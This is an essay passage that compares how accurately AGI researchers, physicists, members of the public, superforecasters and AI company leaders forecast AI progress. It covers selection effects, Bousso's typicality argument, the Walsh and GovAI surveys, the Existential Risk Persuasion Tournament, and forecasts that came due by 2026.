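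Kruel's interviews allow the cleanest comparison, because he asked everyone the same question. AI Impacts puts the median forecast at 2031 for his AGI researchers and 2062 for his other AI researchers, and different wording can't explain the 31-year gap. The sample is small, though, and most of the people in it also appear in the collection of public statements.

### How optimists gather in one field

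AGI researchers may have given early dates because they knew more, because they underestimated how long their own projects would take, or because the field attracted optimists. Grace finds it hard to imagine that the last of these had no effect.

Selection of this kind can produce a large gap between the forecasts of groups that know equally little. For example, 100 students might guess when AI will arrive, with 20 choosing each of 2030, 2050, 2070, 2090 and 2110. Half of those who guessed 2030 go into AGI research, as do a quarter of the 2050 group, a tenth of the 2070 group, a twentieth of the 2090 group and none of the 2110 group.

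- The 18 who join have a median date of 2030.
- The 82 who stay out have a median date of 2070.

The medians are forty years apart even though the students all have the same information. Public statements add a second selection effect, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it.

In principle, the three explanations should produce different patterns in the data. If AGI researchers underestimate their own projects, their predicted waits should all be shorter than other researchers' by about the same proportion. If the field attracts optimists, its dates should resemble the earlier dates given by AI researchers as a whole. If AGI researchers know more, their dates should be closer together. Grace found that the three patterns would look much alike and that each roughly fitted the data. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median for other AI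 researchers, which any of the three explanations could account for.

AGI researchers were much keener than the most-cited AI authors on brain emulation, which played no part in building the leading systems of 2026. If AGI researchers had given early dates because they understood the technology better, they should also have been better at picking the method. This is some evidence that their early dates owed more to selection than to expertise, although Legg was an exception who judged the method well and may also turn out to be right about the date.

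A group affected by selection can still be right. If AI arrives in 2030, the median forecast of the 18 students who joined the field will be exactly right. Anyone who trusted that forecast will also have been right, but won't have learned whose forecasts to trust next time.

### A small sample of physicists

Nobody appears to have surveyed physicists about when AI would arrive. The best substitute is a set of short essays from January 2015, when the website Edge asked scientists, writers and artists what they thought about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* counts nearly 200 contributors, and Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) lists about two dozen physicists and astronomers among them. They were well known and liked writing for the public, so they are not typical of working physicists.

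Several physicists argued that nothing in nature prevents AI. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) described the brain as quarks and electrons arranged to act as a powerful computer, and said that no law of physics rules out a more intelligent arrangement. Tegmark, Hawking, Wilczek and Russell had made the same point in their 2014 article. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when such an arrangement will be built, or whether it ever will be.

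In *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride* (2015), John Mather, a Nobel laureate at NASA, expected general AI "fairly soon" because the world was investing trillions of dollars in electronic hardware. That was a good reason, since cheap computing made neural networks practical.

Mather (2016) did less well on the method. In *Bayesian Program Learning*, he thought AI had come a bit closer because a new program could learn an unfamiliar written character from one example. He contrasted such work with the "serious brute force" behind the most successful methods until then, but the systems of 2026 came mainly from brute force.

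Tegmark gave no date of his own, but he reported that most of the AI researchers at a then-recent conference put the odds of human-level ability at all cognitive tasks "during our lifetime" above 50%. He was 47, so his lifetime might run to about 2050, which is also the median date from the most-cited AI authors. His essay therefore reports the view of AI researchers rather than a separate opinion from physics.

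The 2014 article came closest to giving a date when it compared AI to an alien civilisation that had announced it would arrive in a few decades. It criticised people for preparing for AI about as casually as if they had told the aliens to call when they got here. The comparison suggests that the four authors thought a few decades was a reasonable period to plan for, but they did not give it as a forecast.

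David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, also thought physics guaranteed that AGI was possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including the workings of a brain. But in a 2012 essay he argued that the field had made no progress in sixty years because nobody knew how minds create new explanations. He thought one idea might be enough to solve this, though it would have to be among the best anyone had ever had. His argument was therefore compatible with AGI arriving within a few years or only after several centuries.

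Deutsch was right that a forecaster can't put a date on an idea nobody has had, but he was too confident that AI would make no progress without that idea. He could reply that a machine can prove a theorem without inventing an explanation. That reply has some force, because the evidence that AI can judge what to study is weaker than the evidence that it can prove theorems.

Other physicists expected a long wait. In his three-sentence essay *I Could Be Wrong* (2015), Freeman Dyson wrote that he did not believe thinking machines existed or were likely to exist "in the foreseeable future", and added that he was often wrong. In 1972 he had noticed a link between the Riemann hypothesis and the physics of atomic nuclei, which shaped later work on the problem. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis less than twelve years after the essay. This refutes Dyson's forecast if proving a theorem counts as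 thinking, but he didn't say whether it does.

In *The Odds On AI* (2015), the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre put an "unusually low probability" on general-purpose AI in the near future, because the only known case of advanced intelligence arising took millions of generations of creatures interacting with a rich environment and with one another. This is the argument from evolution again, and it doesn't account for how much a machine could learn from text that people had already written. Aguirre helped launch the forecasting website Metaculus the same year, and its users later did rather well at predicting AI.

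Wilczek took a similar view in a later talk, *Ecology of Intelligence*. He thought machines would take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake human intelligence, because the necessary engineering did not exist. That range covers almost any date after the late 2030s.

Neil Gershenfeld, who directs a centre at MIT that works on the boundary between physics and computing, pointed out in *Yes, But* (2015) that new technologies grow exponentially at first and look revolutionary just before they reach their limits. He thought AI was at that stage. If he meant that growth was about to level off, he was wrong, because the largest training runs were still growing rapidly ten years later.

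Some of the physicists were more interested in other questions. Wilczek (2015), in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that if mind is a property of matter, all intelligence is machine intelligence. The cosmologist Sean Carroll similarly remarked that "we are all machines that think" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2015). Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, looked forward to what thinking machines would reveal about consciousness. Kane, in *What Do I Think About Machines That Think?*, doubted that they would settle the questions he cared about most, such as what dark matter is. Demers (2015), in *Any Questions?*, wanted to know what questions the machines would ask. That was a shrewd question, because in 2026 there was less evidence that AI could choose what to study than that it could do other parts of research.

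Eight of these physicists can be sorted by what they said about timing:

| Position | Physicists |
|---|---|
| Soon | Mather |
| Far off, or unlikely in the near future | Aguirre, Dyson, Wilczek (in the later talk) |
| No forecast of their own | Bousso, Deutsch, Hawking, Tegmark |

Raphael Bousso's reasons for giving no date need a separate explanation.

### Why Bousso's argument gives no date

Bousso (2015), in *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, tried to work out what machines are unlikely to do after they arrive, assuming that we are typical of all intelligent beings, human or artificial. This is close to the self-sampling assumption that philosophers use when discussing how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. A person picked at random from everyone who will ever live has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1%.

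About 100 billion people have been born so far. If thinking machines replaced us and eventually numbered 100 trillion, everyone born so far would be among the first 0.1% of intelligent beings on Earth. Bousso thought we are probably not so unusual, so he considered it extremely unlikely that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of machines would replace us.

Suppose you first give equal chances to two futures, one with 200 billion intelligent beings in total and one with 100 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any being in whichever future occurs, your chance of being the 100-billionth is 500 times higher in the smaller one. Learning that you are roughly the 100-billionth should cut your probability for the larger future from 50% to about 0.2%.

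The argument gives no date because it concerns how many intelligent beings there will be, not when the first machine appears. Human-level AI could arrive in 2030 or 2300, and the number of machines could stay small in either case. Bousso adds that typicality implies humanity will probably die out within a million years, but does not indicate whether AI will be the cause.

Even the claim about numbers is disputable. Bousso concedes that people who lived ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion by the same reasoning. He answers that most of the people who ever live would be right, which makes it a good bet for anyone who doesn't know their place in the order of births. But the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers, would multiply the odds of the larger future by 500 and bring its probability back to 50%. The argument also depends on whether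 machines belong in the same group as people. If they don't, a future with trillions of machines wouldn't make us unusual within our group.

### Physicists and computer scientists in the same collection

Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts forecast well when they get repeated attempts and quick feedback. Physicists get neither when they predict AI, so they should do no better than anyone else. The sample is consistent with this, but it is a very weak test because it contains only one physicist who said "soon" and three who expected a long wait, and phrases such as "fairly soon" have no deadline to check.

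Computer scientists writing for the same collection weren't much more precise. In MIRI's excerpts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote of the work needed to improve deep learning that "we really have no idea how hard it will be". Marti Hearst of Berkeley expected the world to be full of automated instruments long before anyone built a stand-alone sentient brain, if anyone ever did.

DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were among the most confident that human-level AI would come, but they wrote in the same collection that it was not "just around the corner" and would take "a generation of talented researchers". If a generation is 20 to 30 years, that means 2035 to 2045, later than the 2028 that Legg gave on his own. Perhaps the three disagreed, or didn't want to alarm the public.

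Some engineers and physicists recognised how much AI's progress depended on computing power. Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer, wrote that recent advances had come from running old algorithms on faster computers, and that machines would keep getting better at recognising patterns for the same reason. Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing at MIT, called deep learning conceptually shallow, but observed that neural network researchers in the 1980s had been right to say they needed only much larger computers and far more examples. Assuming that this would hold for another ten years would have predicted AI's progress better than most of the forecasts that gave dates.

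### Outsiders who expected AI early

People outside AI gave later dates than AI researchers in some samples but much earlier dates in others, and selection would explain only the later dates.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) put Müller and Bostrom's question about "most human professions" to three groups in January and February 2017. The experts were 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 roboticists. The non-experts were 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site that publishes articles by academics. They had just read about a poker program that had beaten some of the world's best players. Most of these readers had a degree, and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more.

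| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of *The Conversation* | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers' median date is 22 years earlier than the AI experts'. If machines can do most professions before 2050, the readers' date will have been closer. The readers gave arrival by the end of 2026 a 10% chance and the AI experts gave it about 5%. Both were right to think it unlikely, so the early-probability test doesn't show which group forecast better.

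Walsh estimated the medians, including the experts' 2061, by interpolating between the few dates on the form, which jumped from 2050 to 2075. Grace and colleagues also got 2061 in their 2016 survey, but the exact match is partly luck. In an earlier comparison, they described the difference between the two surveys as tiny compared with the gap between researchers from Asia and North America. It is odd that the dates match, because Walsh asked when machines could do most professions, which should happen well before they can do every task.

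Readers also thought that more jobs were at risk. Walsh gave everyone a list of 70 occupations and asked which were likely to be at risk of automation within two decades. Readers picked 36.5 on average, AI experts 31.1 and robotics experts 29.0. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* lists some of the largest disagreements:

| Occupation | Experts who said it was at risk | Readers who said so |
|---|---|---|
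| Economist | 12% | 39% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% |

All four occupations involve a lot of desk work. Since AI has advanced fastest at writing, mathematics and programming, the readers' forecasts for these jobs may prove more accurate by the 2037 deadline. But the readers may simply have said yes more often. To show that they understood which jobs were easier to automate, they would also have to be right about the jobs they considered safe.

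Walsh concluded that researchers might need to dampen the public's expectations. If AI can do the work of most professions by the late 2030s, that will have been bad advice, even though it reflected what most specialists believed.

The American public expected AI even sooner. *High-level machine intelligence*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports a survey of 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When GovAI combined the answers using Grace and colleagues' method, the result was a 50% chance by 2026.

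Such machines had not arrived by that date, so the forecast was too early, and a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 has a Brier score of 0.25. If the machines arrive in 2030, the public's date will have been four years out, compared with 31 years for the AI researchers' date of 2061.

The public's answers are weak evidence of insight, because someone with no idea may answer "about 50%" to any question about chances and then choose a higher number for a later year. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious, giving 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068. The form of the question probably doesn't account for the early dates, because GovAI fixed the years and asked for probabilities, a format that had led machine learning researchers to give later dates in 2016.

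The outsiders' median dates are up to 75 years apart:

| Group | Asked | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Others" in MIRI's collection | Since 2000 | 2101 |
| Contributors to technology reports | 2005 | 2085 |
| Klein's online poll | 2007 | About 2050 |
| Readers of *The Conversation* | 2017 | 2039 |
| US public | 2018 | 2026 |

The groups answered somewhat different questions, but the differences in definition can't explain most of the range in their forecasts. For example, the US public considered a harder target than Walsh's readers did and still gave an earlier date. Whether outsiders did better or worse than experts depends almost entirely on which outsiders are compared.

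### Forecasts that have come due

Short-range forecasts test the groups more directly. Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus ran a tournament in which forecasters made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the average Brier score on the questions resolved by then was 0.146, much better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would earn. The milestone forecasts of the researchers surveyed in 2016 scored 0.21, but the tournament's questions were different and may have been easier, so the gap doesn't show that its forecasters were more skilled.

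In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began comparing forecasts of AI's scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, the actual scores were at the extreme upper end of what they had considered possible. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, and superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

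The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had put on four results that AI went on to achieve:

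| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The experts did better, but a forecast of 50% on all four questions would have easily beaten both groups.

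This is good evidence about accuracy but not about calibration. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply only a 0.2% chance that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 0.003%. But better language models raised all four scores together. If the results were as closely linked as the forecasts allow, the chance of all four would be the lowest figure in each column, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. An 8.6% chance is not very remarkable, so the experts could have been reasonably calibrated but unlucky. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters, particularly as Steinhardt's comparison showed the same error.

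Across all 38 questions that had resolved, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, because the superforecasters did worse on some questions but better on others. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50, and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off.

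So the experts expected more progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The two groups of experts were different people, but specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own subject. If so, the AI experts scored better mainly because AI progressed a lot.

Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the existing trend, also did well in the tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate but did not clearly beat the trend rule. Grace and colleagues had hoped in 2017 that experts could make good forecasts by exploiting regular trends in AI. The tournament results suggest that a forecaster might do as well by extending the trend alone, although many questions concerned rare events or slow changes, which favored the rules.

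The same people also forecast when more advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a question about a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters put a 5% chance on arrival before 2035.

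Superforecasters and AI experts also forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01 and will barely distinguish the groups.

The superforecasters had a good record on political questions, but wording still affected their long-range answers about AGI, which had some of the same faults as the 2016 survey. They put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 at 20.5%, but in a follow-up survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI more strictly, as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much. But about 26% of the superforecasters put the chance by 2070 at 50% or more, while 38% agreed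 that AGI would arise within fifty years, by 2072.

Some teams argued for late dates on the grounds that Kurzweil and others had been wrong before, and this reasoning led them to forecast the benchmarks poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about long-term risks, so forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks is little help in choosing between forecasts of 2046 and 2060.

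### Company leaders and AI experts since 2025

Todd extended the comparison to October 2026 and included the leaders of AI companies. The general public, like the superforecasters, had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months by more than the AI experts had. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone would have forecast well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

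Some of the errors were large. The table includes Todd's forecasts because he was more optimistic than most people on the first two measures, so the typical forecaster was further off.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
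| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Machine learning researchers were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey. AI solved one within two years of the 2024 survey. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86. Few people predicted it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called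 his forecast "pure fantasy".

People who had worked inside the leading companies also did well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to roughly 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a year's worth of predicted progress takes sixteen months. They were grading their own work, and the 70% to 90% range that Todd cites comes from the same group, so it isn't an independent check. Even this scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

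Company leaders have an advantage over short periods because they see models before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also have a reason to exaggerate, since high expectations attract investors. AI progress was speeding up over these eighteen months, so any group that habitually predicted fast progress would have done well. Goertzel and Hall were also close to the work when they predicted, in 2006 and 2011, that progress would be rapid, and the dates they gave were too early.

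Calibration depends on how sure people were as well as what they expected. Todd gave ranges for five of his forecasts. Three results fell within his ranges, and two were far above them. Five forecasts are too few to measure calibration reliably, but the two large misses suggest that his ranges did not allow enough for faster progress. Company leaders seldom attach probabilities to their predictions, so even accurate predictions may not show whether they are well calibrated.

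The cautious groups forecast AI's economic effects more accurately. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by autumn 2026, and Todd judges that they were right.
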